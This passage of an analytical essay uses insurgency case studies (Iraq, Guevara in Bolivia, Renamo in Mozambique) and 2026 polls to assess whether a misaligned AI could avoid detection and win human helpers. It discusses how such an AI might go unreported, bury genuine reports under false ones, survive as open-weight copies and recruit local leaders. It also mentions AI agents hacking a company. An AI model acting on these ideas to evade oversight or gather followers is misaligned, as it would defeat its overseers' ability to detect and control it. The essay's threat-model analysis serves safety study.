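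The difference between those two figures is statistically weak, but it has a plausible explanation. Iraqis angry with the Coalition could punish it safely by doing nothing, while those angry with the insurgents had to make a call that could get them tortured and killed. Insurgents also tried to make the telephone lines useless. In Basra, false and nuisance calls outnumbered genuine ones by at least ten to one, and on some days by 240 to one.

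### Why phones had opposite effects in Iraq and Africa

Mobile phones let villagers inform without visiting a police station, but they also let insurgents coordinate ambushes and set off bombs from a distance. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied the growth of Iraq's phone network to find out which effect was larger. Across 63 districts, adding about two towers in a month was associated with roughly 10 per cent fewer attacks the next month, though this estimate is statistically marginal.

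Their comparison of individual towers is more convincing. They counted attacks around 1,859 towers for 120 days before and after each one began operating. Attacks fell around towers that brought a signal to new areas, but did not clearly fall around towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. If the phone company had been building in places that were about to become calmer, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower. Bomb attacks fell most clearly, even though insurgents could now use phones as detonators.

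The Coalition could also listen to insurgents' calls, which might explain the drop in attacks without any informers. Shapiro and Weidmann reason that intercepted calls would mostly expose senior insurgents who operated over a wide area, so attacks would fall across a district but not especially near a new tower. Tips from residents should also reduce attacks near the tower. Attacks fell both across districts and near new towers, so Shapiro and Weidmann think tips were the main cause.

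Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found that phone coverage in Africa had the opposite effect and made violent conflict more likely. They divided the continent into squares 55 kilometres across. According to Shapiro and Weidmann's summary, new coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict in a square the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Pierskalla and Hollenbach argue that phones help political groups organise and cooperate.

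Both findings can be right, because a tip helps only a government that can act on it. The three-player model multiplies information by force, so if an army cannot reach the village, tips achieve almost nothing, however many people call. In that case, phones mainly help the rebels. Shapiro and Weidmann think many African governments were in this position, while the Coalition was not. Shapiro and Siegel's *Coordination and security* similarly describes two competing effects of phones, which help rebels coordinate but also help the government's side.

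Some of the African result may come from better reporting, since news of violence travels further from places with phones, but Shapiro and Weidmann doubt that this explains all of it. The mechanism is also unsettled. Bailard (2015), who studied ethnic groups instead of map squares, found only mixed support for two possible mechanisms. Comparing African states with and without capable armies would be a better test than comparing Africa with Iraq.

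### Sympathy or control

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that civilian collaboration depends more on who controls the territory than on which side civilians favor. Villagers who live near an army garrison can help the army safely but risk punishment if they help the rebels. If the garrison leaves and the rebels move in, many of the same villagers will help the rebels. Kalyvas also argues that violence against civilians works better when it targets only those who helped the enemy, because obeying an armed group that punishes everyone brings no safety.

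The basic three-player model leaves out much of this, because its informers are anonymous and its rebels do not target civilians. The Iraqi evidence partly supports both accounts. A phone tower makes informing less dangerous without changing which side people prefer. If tips explain the fall in attacks around new towers, many Iraqis must have been willing to inform but afraid to. In a wartime Baghdad survey that Shaver and Shapiro also report, people who had witnessed crimes and not told the authorities most often gave fear of revenge as the reason.

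Control alone is a weaker explanation for the effect of civilian deaths. An accidental killing rarely changes who controls a province, yet the number of tips changed within a week. People seem to have reacted to how each side treated them. The effect on attacks was strongest in areas with mixed populations, where competing militias probably made it harder for any one group to intimidate everybody. Control may determine how free people are to choose, and sympathy matters more once they have some freedom. A force that relies on fear can stop even hostile neighbours from informing, but only while it can find out who informed.

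### The odds of silence

Suppose each person who knows of a hidden force informs with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that they all stay silent is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of people. That gives 0.36 for 50 people and 0.02 for 200, so even Lawrence's passive 98 per cent would not protect a force if the other 2 per cent talked. For an even chance that 200 people all stay silent, no more than about one in 290 could be willing to inform. If the 2 per cent is a monthly risk, the chance that 50 people keep the secret falls to 0.05 over three months.

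| People who know | One report is enough | Two reports are needed | Loyalty is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The second column gives the probabilities if the army wants confirmation. Condra and Shapiro write that the Coalition generally raided only when it had two independent sources, though it considered single reports when planning patrols. Requiring a second source helps a force that few people know about, but makes little difference if 200 people know about it.

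Neighbours share relatives, grievances and fears, so their decisions to inform are not independent. Suppose four villages in five are completely loyal, and each person in the fifth has a 10 per cent chance of informing. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that nobody informs is about 0.80 whether 50 or 200 people know. Fear that affects a whole village has the same effect. A force in such a village can be far safer than a calculation assuming independence suggests, but a massacre or a new anonymous phone line could make many people willing to inform at once.

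### Who could inform on an AI

A villager who sees armed strangers in the woods has a good idea what they are, but someone who comes across a misaligned AI may not realise what it is. Its operators are best placed to recognise it, but it may produce more logs than they can read, and the logs may look like ordinary work. Data centre staff might blame the extra load on a thief mining cryptocurrency. A paid helper may know about only one errand and believe a person ordered it. He may also have a reason to keep quiet, since police have arrested people hired online for illegal jobs. Users see only their own conversations and could take a strange request for a mistake.

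For an AI, the 2 per cent in the calculation would be the chance that a witness understands what he has seen multiplied by the chance that he then reports it. If one witness in 25 understands and half of those report it, the result is again 2 per cent. Witnesses who did understand would have little reason to protect the AI. In the three-player model, a community with no leaning towards the rebels informs as soon as the government offers it anything or the rebels do it any harm. But an AI with no sympathisers could still go unreported for a time because witnesses did not understand what they had seen.

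That protection could disappear quickly. Logs can last for years, so once one engineer has worked out how to recognize a hidden AI, others can search their own logs for the same signs. An AI might try to bury genuine reports under false ones, as Iraqi insurgents did, and it could produce them with far less effort. The reports would also have to reach someone able to act. A developer can shut down a model on its own machines, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot remove those copies.

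## Guevara in Bolivia

In November 1966 Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who had helped Fidel Castro win power in Cuba, entered Bolivia to start another revolution. He had veteran fighters, money and weapons, but no following among the people living where he planned to fight. The army destroyed his band within a year. RAND's list of insurgencies leaves out early failures of this kind.

### The foco theory

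In his manual *Guerrilla Warfare* (1967, first published in 1960), Guevara drew three lessons from Cuba: popular forces can defeat an army, they should fight mainly in the countryside in the poorer parts of Latin America, and they need not wait for all the conditions for revolution to exist, because the insurrection can create them.

The third lesson became the core of the foco theory, named after the Spanish word for a focus or point of origin. In this theory, a small group of dedicated fighters settles in a remote area and attacks army patrols. The army spreads out to protect towns and roads, which makes it easier to ambush. Each victory persuades more peasants that the rebels can win, so more of them join, and local discontent grows into a general revolt.

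Yet Guevara also wrote in the manual that the full help of local people is "an indispensable condition". He argued that bandit gangs may be brave, loyal to a leader and familiar with the country, but the authorities always catch them because nobody supports the gangs. In a 1963 essay, he wrote that fighting a guerrilla war without the population's support leads to "inevitable disaster".

These claims are compatible only if a guerrilla band can survive without popular support long enough to win it. The manual says guerrillas should build support gradually. They first ask villagers only to keep quiet about what they see, then seek help from the most reliable ones, and later use them as messengers, porters and guides. Even the first stage requires villagers to protect strangers. If the theory is right, though, a force without a following can create one by fighting well, which casts doubt on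 step 3 of the argument about AI.

### Strangers at Ñancahuazú

Robert Jones, a US Army historian, writes in *Today a New Stage Begins* that Guevara expected the war to last seven to ten years. Guevara started training with 16 Cubans and seven Bolivians. The band peaked at 45 fighters in March 1967, 24 of them Bolivian. At least twelve of the Cubans were officers, and several had fought in Castro's war.

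Guevara's agents had bought a 3,000-acre farm near the Ñancahuazú river, in Bolivia's rugged south-east. Few people lived there, which made it a good place to hide but a poor one to find recruits, and strangers stood out. The nearest neighbour decided that the newcomers were making cocaine and, according to Guevara's campaign diary, *El Diario del Che Guevara en Bolivia* (2021), offered to join the business. Police searched the farm in January.

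Mario Monje, who led the Bolivian Communist Party, had promised Guevara twenty men. On 31 December he visited the camp and demanded political and military command while the war stayed within Bolivia. Guevara refused. Monje then told the Bolivians in the camp to choose between the party and Guevara's band. They all stayed, but the party withheld its active support.

In January the men began to study Quechua, a highland Indian language, although the Indians around Ñancahuazú spoke Guaraní. The mistake suggests they knew little about the region. But the diary describes many conversations with farmers, so language was probably not the main obstacle.

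Guevara also had little to offer these farmers. He wrote in his manual that country people fight above all for land, and he called the guerrilla "an agrarian revolutionary". But Bolivia had already had a revolution in 1952, and the land reform that followed gave ten-hectare plots to 16,000 families. Jones says many peasants in the area were there because of the reform. President René Barrientos had won more than 60 per cent of the vote, and in July 1967 Guevara noted that farm unions in Cochabamba had formed a party to back the president. The Bolivian communists who briefed Guevara in Cuba, however, had told him that discontent was widespread.

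### What the diary records

Guevara ended each month with a summary. The table gives what he wrote about support in the spring and early summer of 1967.

| Month | Recruits | Supplies and contacts | Informing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Bolivians, mostly poor fighters; two deserted | Army trying to isolate the band | Four men in the band might inform |
| April | Not one | Isolation "total" | Peasants inform, but slowly and badly |
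| May | No peasants at all | No contact with Havana, La Paz or the rearguard | Army has arrested all who helped in one district |
| June | Still no peasants | Needs medical and military supplies from La Paz | Army turning whole communities into informers |

In June Guevara described a vicious circle. To recruit peasants, the band had to operate permanently in a populated area, and for that it needed more men. He now hoped for 50 to 100 recruits from the city. In his last summary, for September, he wrote that the peasants were not helping at all and were becoming informers.

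No local peasant enlisted. The closest to an exception was Apolinar, a labourer on the guerrillas' own farm who joined in December, but he was a party worker whose home was in Viacha, near La Paz.

The band bought much of its food. In July, Guevara wrote that when he offered high prices, peasants acted from self-interest as well as fear and found what he wanted. He paid guides between 40 and 150 pesos, and at an absent farmer's house he left a note listing what his men had eaten. But sellers were often days apart. A training march planned for 25 days took 48, during which the men ate monkeys, hawks and finally a horse, and several developed swollen limbs from hunger.

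Money was much less useful for buying silence, because the army could pay too. In April a farmer's son and a farmhand reported the band to collect a reward several times larger than a guide's fee. In May the guerrillas sent a sawmill manager to buy supplies and held his 17-year-old son hostage. The authorities arrested the manager, and he told them everything.

Guevara considered fear as an alternative. In his April summary, he predicted that "planned terror" would make most peasants neutral and that support would come later. Time reported in 1968 that an early version of the diary softened such passages to "discipline" or "pressure". In practice, his men detained farmers, threatened them and usually released them within a day or two. The army stayed in the area after the guerrillas moved on, so villagers had more reason to fear the army.

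### How the band fell apart

In mid-April two members of the band had high fevers and could not keep up. Guevara left them with a rearguard under a Cuban officer known as Joaquín, whom he told to wait three days. Guerrillas with friends in the area might have left the two in a farmhouse instead. Guevara's group and Joaquín's searched for each other for the next four and a half months and never met. Neither had a network of villagers who could carry messages or say where the other had gone.

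Joaquín's group eventually asked for help from Honorato Rojas, a farmer whom Guevara had met in February. The band's doctor had treated Rojas's children, but Guevara had judged Rojas incapable of helping and potentially dangerous because he could not foresee the danger he might bring. On 31 August Rojas led the group to a river ford, where waiting soldiers killed nearly all of its members.

Guevara's own group could not replace its losses either. It was down to 24 men by the end of June, when he wrote that each death was a serious defeat, even if the army did not know it. His asthma was getting worse, and in July his men seized the town of Samaipata partly to get medicine, but they came back without the drugs he needed. The army's pursuit also forced the guerrillas to abandon most of their supplies, including his remaining asthma medicine, according to Time's *Che*.

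In late September an ambush killed three guerrillas and two others deserted, leaving 17. On 7 October the guerrillas gave an old woman herding goats 50 pesos to say nothing, though Guevara doubted she would keep her word. Local people reported the band, and on 8 October soldiers surrounded it in a ravine and captured Guevara. They shot him the next day. Six of his men broke out of the encirclement, and five of them survived to continue the struggle, according to The Militant's *Preface and introduction to 'Pombo'*.

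### Other explanations

Guevara's band was already shrinking, with no way to recover, before American-trained troops arrived. Barrientos asked the United States for help in the spring, and US Special Forces trained a battalion of Bolivian rangers, but the rangers reached the area only in late September. By then ordinary Bolivian troops had destroyed Joaquín's group and Guevara had lost about half his fighters. The rangers captured Guevara, probably sooner than would have happened without them, but American training doesn't explain the band's earlier decline.

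The loss of the city network did more damage. Tania, an agent who had spent two years building contacts in La Paz, left her jeep in the town of Camiri. Jones says police found notebooks in it listing the whole network and raided safe houses across the country within a week. That may overstate how fast the network collapsed, since Loyola Guzmán, who managed its money, remained free until September. But the band had lost touch with the city long before then. Cuba had money and was willing to send it, but had no way to deliver it.

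Guevara's band lacked local support. A working network might have kept it alive for longer and sent it recruits, but the network would still have needed some local help. In his instructions of January 1967, printed in *The Bolivian Diary* (2005), Guevara planned for trucking firms and grocery shops to move supplies from the cities to the towns, and from there to villages or peasant houses, where the guerrillas would collect them. The last stage therefore depended on a peasant who could be trusted.

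In his introduction to the diary, Castro blamed Monje, the party leader, and accused him of treachery, according to a review in Mainstream Weekly. The party could certainly have supplied more men, but they would have come mainly from the cities and mines, and the farmers of Ñancahuazú would have had no more reason to protect them than the men Guevara already had.

Some writers on the left think Guevara looked for support among the wrong people. Socialist Alternative argues that he never grasped the potential of Bolivia's miners, despite having seen their strength as a young man. The miners were organised and had a grievance. In June 1967 troops attacked them at the Siglo XX mine, and Argentine radio reported 87 casualties. This explanation is compatible with the claim that the band lacked a constituency, because the miners, who might have been one, were in the highlands, far from the guerrillas.

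Guevara also had bad luck. Two men drowned on the training march, and in March two deserters led the police to the camp before he was ready to fight. But the deserters had joined only recently, mainly for pay, according to Jones. An oil worker also reported the band to the army on the same day. With so many people willing to talk, the army would have found the band eventually. The guerrillas increased the danger by taking photographs and keeping diaries, which soldiers found.

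### Why Cuba was different

Castro's war had begun with an even worse disaster. In December 1956 he landed in eastern Cuba with a party of 82, including Guevara. The army scattered them within days, and only about twenty regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains, fewer than Guevara had at Ñancahuazú.

They survived because people were already prepared to help. Before the landing, Castro's movement had made contact with Crescencio Pérez, a peasant leader whose relatives and friends hid the survivors, fed them and guided them through the mountains. Many peasants there had no title to their land and feared eviction. The movement also had members in nearby towns, who sent about fifty recruits in March 1957. Cuba's ruler, Fulgencio Batista, had taken power in a coup. Castro was a Cuban politician with a national following.

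This support wasn't always reliable. Guevara's *Diary Of A Combatant* entry for 11 January 1957 records that the promised food had not arrived and that four volunteers from the town of Manzanillo had gone home, complaining about the lack of weapons. A peasant guide, Eutimio Guerra, betrayed the band to the army. But the band had other guides and volunteers, so it could survive the loss of a few.

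Guevara (1961) accepted that Cuba had some unusual features but disagreed with critics who thought it too exceptional to serve as a model. The comparison with Bolivia favours those critics. The same commander, with some of the same men, succeeded in Cuba with a popular following and failed in Bolivia without one. But other things had changed by 1967. Guevara was older and sicker, and after Castro's victory governments across Latin America were watching for guerrillas.

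### Skill without a following

The Bolivian band fought well enough to give a fair test of the foco theory's prediction that peasants would join guerrillas who won fights. On 23 March it killed seven soldiers and captured 14 without losing a man. On 10 April it ambushed the army twice, killing eight soldiers and capturing 28 while losing one Cuban. In June Guevara wrote that the guerrillas' legend was growing like foam and that people thought them invincible supermen. Yet no peasants joined. The victories had made the band famous but had given local people no reason to risk their farms and families for it.

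The campaign was a weak test of persuasion. The guerrillas pulled teeth, treated children and explained their aims, but they seldom stayed anywhere for more than a few days. One failure under those conditions does not show that persuasion never builds a following, or that the guerrillas would have failed among Bolivia's miners.

The guerrillas did win over at least one person. In June a young man called Paulino warned them that three supposed pig traders were spies, which he had learned from his girlfriend, the local mayor's daughter. He then agreed to carry messages to Cochabamba. A month later the army was hunting him for guiding the band, and his sister said that soldiers had taken away all the men of the nearby village of Moroco. Guevara had persuaded Paulino within days but could not protect him or his neighbours. An AI could talk to people without travelling to their homes, so it might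 recruit someone like Paulino far more easily, but it would still need a way to protect him once others found out.

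## Renamo in Mozambique

Renamo, the Mozambican National Resistance, is the strongest evidence against step 3 of the argument about AI, which holds that a force without a constituency cannot build one. A foreign intelligence service created Renamo, so it began with no popular following. Guevara's band in Bolivia also began without one and enlisted no local peasants in eleven months, but Renamo fought for some fifteen years, ran whole districts, and won about 38 per cent of the vote in Mozambique's 1994 parliamentary election.

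### Made in Rhodesia

The Frelimo movement fought Portuguese rule in Mozambique for ten years, then took power at independence in 1975 and set up a one-party Marxist state. It also sheltered guerrillas fighting the white-minority government of neighbouring Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Rhodesian intelligence officers responded by training and paying Mozambicans who had fallen out with Frelimo.

Renamo's first commander, André Matsangaissa, had escaped from a Frelimo prison camp. William Minter recounts in *Inside Renamo* (1989) that Matsangaissa went back with Rhodesian help and freed as many as 300 inmates. One man who trained beside them told Minter that most were glad to be out of prison but did not want to be in Renamo. Others remembered them as bitter and eager for revenge. Renamo therefore had a few natural recruits from the start, but no broad popular following. When Matsangaissa died in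 1979 and Afonso Dhlakama replaced him, Renamo had between 1,000 and 2,000 fighters, according to RAND's case history.

When Rhodesia's white government fell in 1980, South Africa's apartheid government took over Renamo. Its motive was similar, since Frelimo was also sheltering the African National Congress. Renamo's headquarters staff worked from a base in South Africa until December 1983. By then, according to RAND, the force had grown to nearly 20,000. The CIA's *Mozambique* (1988) gives the same figure five years later.

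Diaries that government troops captured in 1985 show how South Africa supplied Renamo. In January 1984 Dhlakama's secretary noted that South Africa would deliver half a year's supplies early, in 25 flights carrying 500 pallets, because it was about to sign a treaty with Mozambique. Under that treaty, the Nkomati Accord of March 1984, South Africa promised to stop helping Renamo. In June Dhlakama wrote to a South African officer that his men had run out of war material, mainly in the centre and south, and reminded him of a pledge to keep helping in secret. South African officers later told a Renamo delegation that aircraft had made 14 deliveries between May and July.

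Sources disagree about how much aid South Africa sent Renamo after 1984. RAND calls it severely limited and inconsistent. Minter, who interviewed former fighters in late 1988, heard of supply flights and sea landings as late as that year, and concluded that little had changed except the secrecy. *The Gersony Report and RENAMO* (Barrows 1988), a memorandum on the views of US intelligence analysts, reports that the aid had shrunk considerably and that Renamo could survive without it at a reduced level. That forecast was bold, since losing a sponsor has often ruined insurgencies, but it makes sense if South Africa mostly supplied weapons, radios and training while Renamo got its food and soldiers inside Mozambique.

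### An army of captives

Renamo got most of those soldiers by kidnapping them. Minter interviewed 32 people who had taken part in the war on Renamo's side, and all 27 who had joined inside Mozambique said armed men had taken them. One was taken while cycling to his grandparents' house. Another worked on a sugar estate where Renamo seized 182 people in a day and put 80 of them through military training.

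Former rebels have an obvious reason to say they were forced to join, and half of Minter's interviewees were prisoners. So he also asked them about their fellow trainees. Twelve said Renamo had abducted every man they had trained with. The highest estimate of volunteers came from a sector commander, who sent 70 to 90 recruits for training every six months and thought 15 to 20 of them might have come willingly. Minter concluded that Renamo had forced at least 90 per cent of its rank and file to join. That may be somewhat high, because the most loyal fighters were the least likely to surrender and talk to him, but even by the commander's estimate, volunteers were a clear minority.

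Renamo used several methods to keep its captives from leaving. Thirteen of the interviewees knew of soldiers whom Renamo had executed for trying to escape. Commanders told their men that the government would shoot anyone who surrendered. Renamo also posted recruits far from home, where they might not speak the local language. One peasant who had never left his district before spent more than a year in another province, and escaped only when he slipped into a company marching back to his own province. In parts of the south, veterans had orders to kill soldiers who hesitated in battle.

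Many forced recruits still escaped. The radio log of one sector commander lists 69 desertions in eight months from a force of about 425, and Renamo carried out more raids to replace such losses. Charles Wolf had argued that compelling men to join makes volunteers harder to find. Renamo avoided this problem because it needed very few volunteers, only enough to guard the forced recruits.

### The Gersony report

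By early 1988 about 870,000 Mozambicans had fled to neighbouring countries. The US State Department hired a consultant, Robert Gersony, to find out why. He interviewed 196 refugees and displaced people at 25 sites in five countries. He chose them as randomly as he could and took their accounts in their own languages. Cultural Survival's *Rebels Create Havoc in Mozambique* reprints his report.

Gersony sorted the places refugees described by how Renamo treated the people there. In "tax areas", fighters came every week or month for food, and demanded sex from women and girls. They kept their demands just low enough that most families stayed. In "control areas", captives farmed for Renamo and carried its loads, sometimes on marches of a week or more, and guards beat or killed porters who fell behind. Captives who tried to escape were often killed. In "destruction areas", Renamo attacked villages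 around dawn, looted and burned the houses, and marched some of the survivors away.

The roughly 170 refugees who had arrived in 1987 and 1988 reported about 600 murders by Renamo, 94 per cent of all the murders they reported. From this Gersony estimated that Renamo might have murdered 100,000 civilians. He called the figure conservative but did not show how he reached it. If each of the 200,000 or more displaced families had witnessed as many separate murders, on average, as each of those refugees reported, the total would exceed 700,000. Many families must have seen the same killings, so the total had to be reduced, but the interviews give no way to calculate by how much. Barrows called the extrapolation statistically unjustified, though he added that one group of analysts thought the true number could as easily be higher.

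Barrows's other criticism is more serious for what the report can show about popular support. Gersony interviewed refugees, so he could not have met people who lived contentedly under Renamo and had no reason to be in a camp. Barrows suggested adding "support areas" to the three types, and cited foreign hostages who had seen villagers greet Renamo columns without fear. The Heritage Foundation's *The Controversial State Department Report on Mozambique* complained that by asking about the war, Gersony had missed what Frelimo did to people outside the war.

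None of this refutes the report's account of Renamo's methods. Refugees in camps up to 1,500 miles apart described the same practices, Minter's former Renamo fighters described many of them too, and Barrows agreed that Renamo used brutality systematically when it suited its purposes. The violence also hurt Renamo abroad. RAND says that support for Renamo among American Republicans fell considerably after a massacre at Homoine in 1987, in which nearly 400 people died. According to Mozambique History Net's *Dossier MZ-0020*, the Gersony report helped keep the Reagan administration, which armed anti-communist rebels elsewhere, from backing Renamo.

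### Why chiefs in Erati changed sides

The best evidence that some people wanted Renamo comes from Erati, a district in the northern province of Nampula. The French anthropologist Christian Geffray spent nine months there between 1983 and 1985, before the war reached it, and returned for four months in 1988. In *Vivre et manger en guerre au Mozambique*, he traces the district's split to Frelimo's communal villages.

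Frelimo wanted to gather scattered farming families into planned settlements, each with a party secretary, a militia and a cooperative shop. At first people in Erati complied only for show. Each family spent about thirty days building a hut in the official village, then went home to its own fields, fruit trees and graves. But the families on whose land the village stood held the party posts and controlled the shop, the only source of manufactured goods. Officials mocked the traditional chiefs and sometimes jailed or beat them. In 1983 the government also expelled unemployed young people from the cities, and many came back to the countryside humiliated and idle.

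In March 1985, as Renamo approached, soldiers and militiamen burned the outlying homes and drove everyone into the villages, which grew to three or four times their former size. Families had to leave behind fruit trees and part of their stored cassava, and many went hungry.

Renamo's men then killed village secretaries, party officials, militiamen and members of their families. They burned the village houses but took care to spare ancestral altars, chapels and mosques, and they invited people to go home. They also treated the chiefs as rulers again. During 1986 nearly all the Macuane, whom both the Portuguese and Frelimo had neglected, followed their chiefs to Renamo. Their neighbours the Erati, Chaka and Mmeto, who had long supplied local officials and had close ties to the town, stayed with the government just as solidly. Renamo made all these groups the same offer, but it won over only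 the people whom the state had already excluded.

Renamo stayed separate from its new followers. Most soldiers at the local base were captives from other regions, few people there spoke the local language, and civilians could not enter. The chiefs ran daily life and collected food for the soldiers. Geffray calculated that 300 soldiers, each eating 600 grams of cassava flour a day, needed about 66 tonnes a year. Each chief had a fixed day of the week to deliver his share. The chiefs also moved families onto empty land around the base, where thousands of people could report any suspicious movement within about ten kilometres. In exchange, Renamo kept the army away.

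This arrangement gave Renamo most of what a guerrilla force needs from a population, and Renamo had to win over only the chiefs, not every household. The army understood how much Renamo depended on the population, so in its largest operations it emptied the rebel countryside of people to keep Renamo from coming back.

Life under Renamo was hard even for those who had chosen it. They lost all access to markets, went four years without salt and wore bark or woven banana leaves. During a famine around the base in 1986 and 1987, Renamo shot people who stole cassava. Families received captives from Renamo's raids, and many families put them to work as slaves.

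### Real followers or frightened ones?

In *Interpretations Matter* (1992), Bridget O'Laughlin, an anthropologist who had worked in Mozambique for more than a decade, argued that Geffray had used a local quarrel to explain too much. She objected that he acknowledged Renamo's foreign sponsors but left them out of his analysis. Renamo's bases often clustered near the Rhodesian, South African and Malawian borders, which suggests that supply lines mattered at least as much as local resentments. Renamo also massacred travellers on the roads. Geffray explained this by saying that travellers belonged to the townspeople's world, but every rural family O'Laughlin had met had relatives or friends who used those roads. She thought the massacres made more sense if Renamo was trying to wreck the economy and was not yet concerned with winning people over.

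She also pointed out that Renamo already held much of the neighbouring province of Zambezia when the army forced Erati's people into villages to keep them away from the rebels. If so, the war had helped create the grievance that Renamo then used. This weakens Geffray's account of why the war began, but leaves his evidence that the Macuane chose Renamo largely intact. It also makes the case a more worrying precedent, because a force without followers may be able to gain them by provoking its opponent into actions that turn people against it.

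Minter warned against reading dislike of Frelimo as support for Renamo, since people could be passive or support neither side. Officials in Zambezia told him that some villagers had welcomed the rebels but within months were calling them thieves and murderers. The officials were not neutral, but Geffray also expected people to become disenchanted with Renamo.

In the government-held part of Erati, people found a way to satisfy both armies. Renamo had burned their village houses, in some places several times, so each family built a grass hut on the site, too low for an adult to stand in, and lived on its own land outside the village. Officials could then report that the village existed again, and an outsider would have taken the huts as a sign of loyalty to Frelimo, but Renamo could see that nobody lived there.

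Region also mattered. Minter's interviewees thought that 80 to 90 per cent of Renamo's commanders spoke Shona, a language of central Mozambique, while Frelimo's best-known figures came from the south. Minter attributes the number of Shona-speakers mainly to geography, since Rhodesia had recruited just across its border and the earliest recruits had risen to command. But Renamo's spokesmen also used regional resentment, accusing southerners of running the country at the expense of the centre, and Barrows thought the complaint had some merit. The appeal had limits, as shown when a commander who was not a Shona-speaker broke away in 1987, partly because he resented the circle around Dhlakama.

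Later research has moved somewhat closer to Geffray's view. *The vagaries of violence and power in post-colonial Mozambique* argues that resistance to Frelimo's authoritarian rule explains how Renamo grew beyond its origins, and that Renamo's extreme violence hid the support it had in certain regions.

### What the 1994 vote can show

Frelimo and Renamo signed a peace agreement in Rome in 1992, after twelve rounds of talks. UN peacekeepers then oversaw disarmament and an election (Levine 2019). Frelimo won with about 44 per cent of the parliamentary vote to Renamo's 38.

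The ballot was secret and foreign observers were present, so fear of Renamo's soldiers cannot easily explain such a large share of the vote. More than a third of voters chose a movement that had burned villages and kidnapped children. But voting for Renamo once was a much smaller sacrifice than giving it a load of cassava every week, and the election came two years after the fighting stopped. Some people must have voted for Renamo as the only serious alternative to Frelimo, and others may have feared that it would go back to war if it was humiliated. The election is good evidence that Renamo had a constituency by 1994. It is much weaker evidence of how many people had willingly helped Renamo in 1986, or whether they would have done so without soldiers nearby.

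### Money and the wrong recruits

Renamo could win people over, yet it often terrorised them. In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein (2006) compares four rebel movements in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, and traces their conduct to what they had at the start. Rebel leaders cannot easily tell a committed recruit from one who wants loot. A movement with money can pay recruits at once, which attracts opportunists. A poor movement can offer only promises, so its recruits tend to believe in the cause or trust the organisers.

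Committed fighters and opportunists also treat civilians differently. Committed fighters will accept hardship and discipline, but opportunists take what they want, and a leader who punishes them for it may lose them. A poor movement also has to bargain with villagers for food, while one with a rich sponsor can keep fighting even if it makes enemies of them.

Renamo fits the prediction, since it had rich sponsors and treated civilians terribly. It fits the mechanism less well, because although the Rhodesians paid its early recruits, most later soldiers were captives who received little. One man deserted because Renamo had not paid him the 300 meticais (about 70 US cents) a day it had promised. Foreign weapons may have mattered more to Renamo than foreign money, because they let a small core of willing men seize both soldiers and food.

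The timing also fits the theory poorly. If outside resources make rebels abusive, Renamo should have become gentler as South African aid declined. It did bargain with the chiefs in Erati, but RAND says that its violence across the country kept rising until 1991, and Barrows suspected that famine and other shortages were making the violence worse. Perhaps a movement's first recruits set habits that outlast the money. An AI with money but no cause would start in the position that Weinstein considers dangerous, with helpers who came for the pay and would have little reason to protect the AI.

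### What an AI would have to copy

Renamo had a sponsor that could wait years for results. About nine years passed between Renamo's founding and the Macuane chiefs' decision to join it, and for much of that time it could offer ordinary Mozambicans almost nothing. A government or company might support an AI in the same way. The AI might also need less support than guerrillas, who must eat every day. A stored copy of a model costs almost nothing to keep, although it can't win followers while it is in storage.

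Renamo also found grievances it could do something about. The Macuane hated the villages, and Renamo burned them down and let people go home. An AI could look for resentful people far faster than Renamo's scouts did, but it would also have to give them visible relief that their own government refused them.

The chiefs' support seems the hardest condition for an AI to copy. An AI could speak to the Macuane in their own language, which most of Renamo's soldiers could not, but families followed a chief into rebel territory because he already had authority over them. An AI would need people with similar standing, such as pastors, union organisers or local politicians, and it could approach thousands of them at once. Those who agreed would face the same kind of danger as the Macuane chiefs, who had defied a government that burned homes and jailed its opponents, but Renamo could put several hundred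 armed men between the chiefs and the army.

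## Who would side with an AI: public opinion in 2026

The Macuane were already at odds with Mozambique's government when Renamo reached them. Step 2 of the argument about AI holds that a misaligned AI would find no such group. Opinion polls test this imperfectly, because pollsters ask what people think of AI and seldom ask what they would do for one. But polls can show how many people start out hostile to AI and roughly how many might be sympathetic.

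### A hostile majority

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That answer bears more directly on step 2, since a person can dislike the pace of AI without having a view on who should be in charge.

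The 8 per cent who told AP-NORC that AI was advancing too slowly is probably too high. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 2 per cent said too slowly. Another 16 per cent were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 per cent, so some of its 8 per cent may have had no opinion and picked an answer anyway. YouGov (2026) found that just 1 per cent thought AI was moving too slowly.

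In September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,202 adults. Quinnipiac asked only about what AI "could potentially" do, so the 73 per cent who were at least somewhat concerned did not all expect a catastrophe.

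The poll also came when warnings about rogue agents were in the news, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Some of the alarm may fade, but answers to a more everyday question hardly changed after the hack. In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did.

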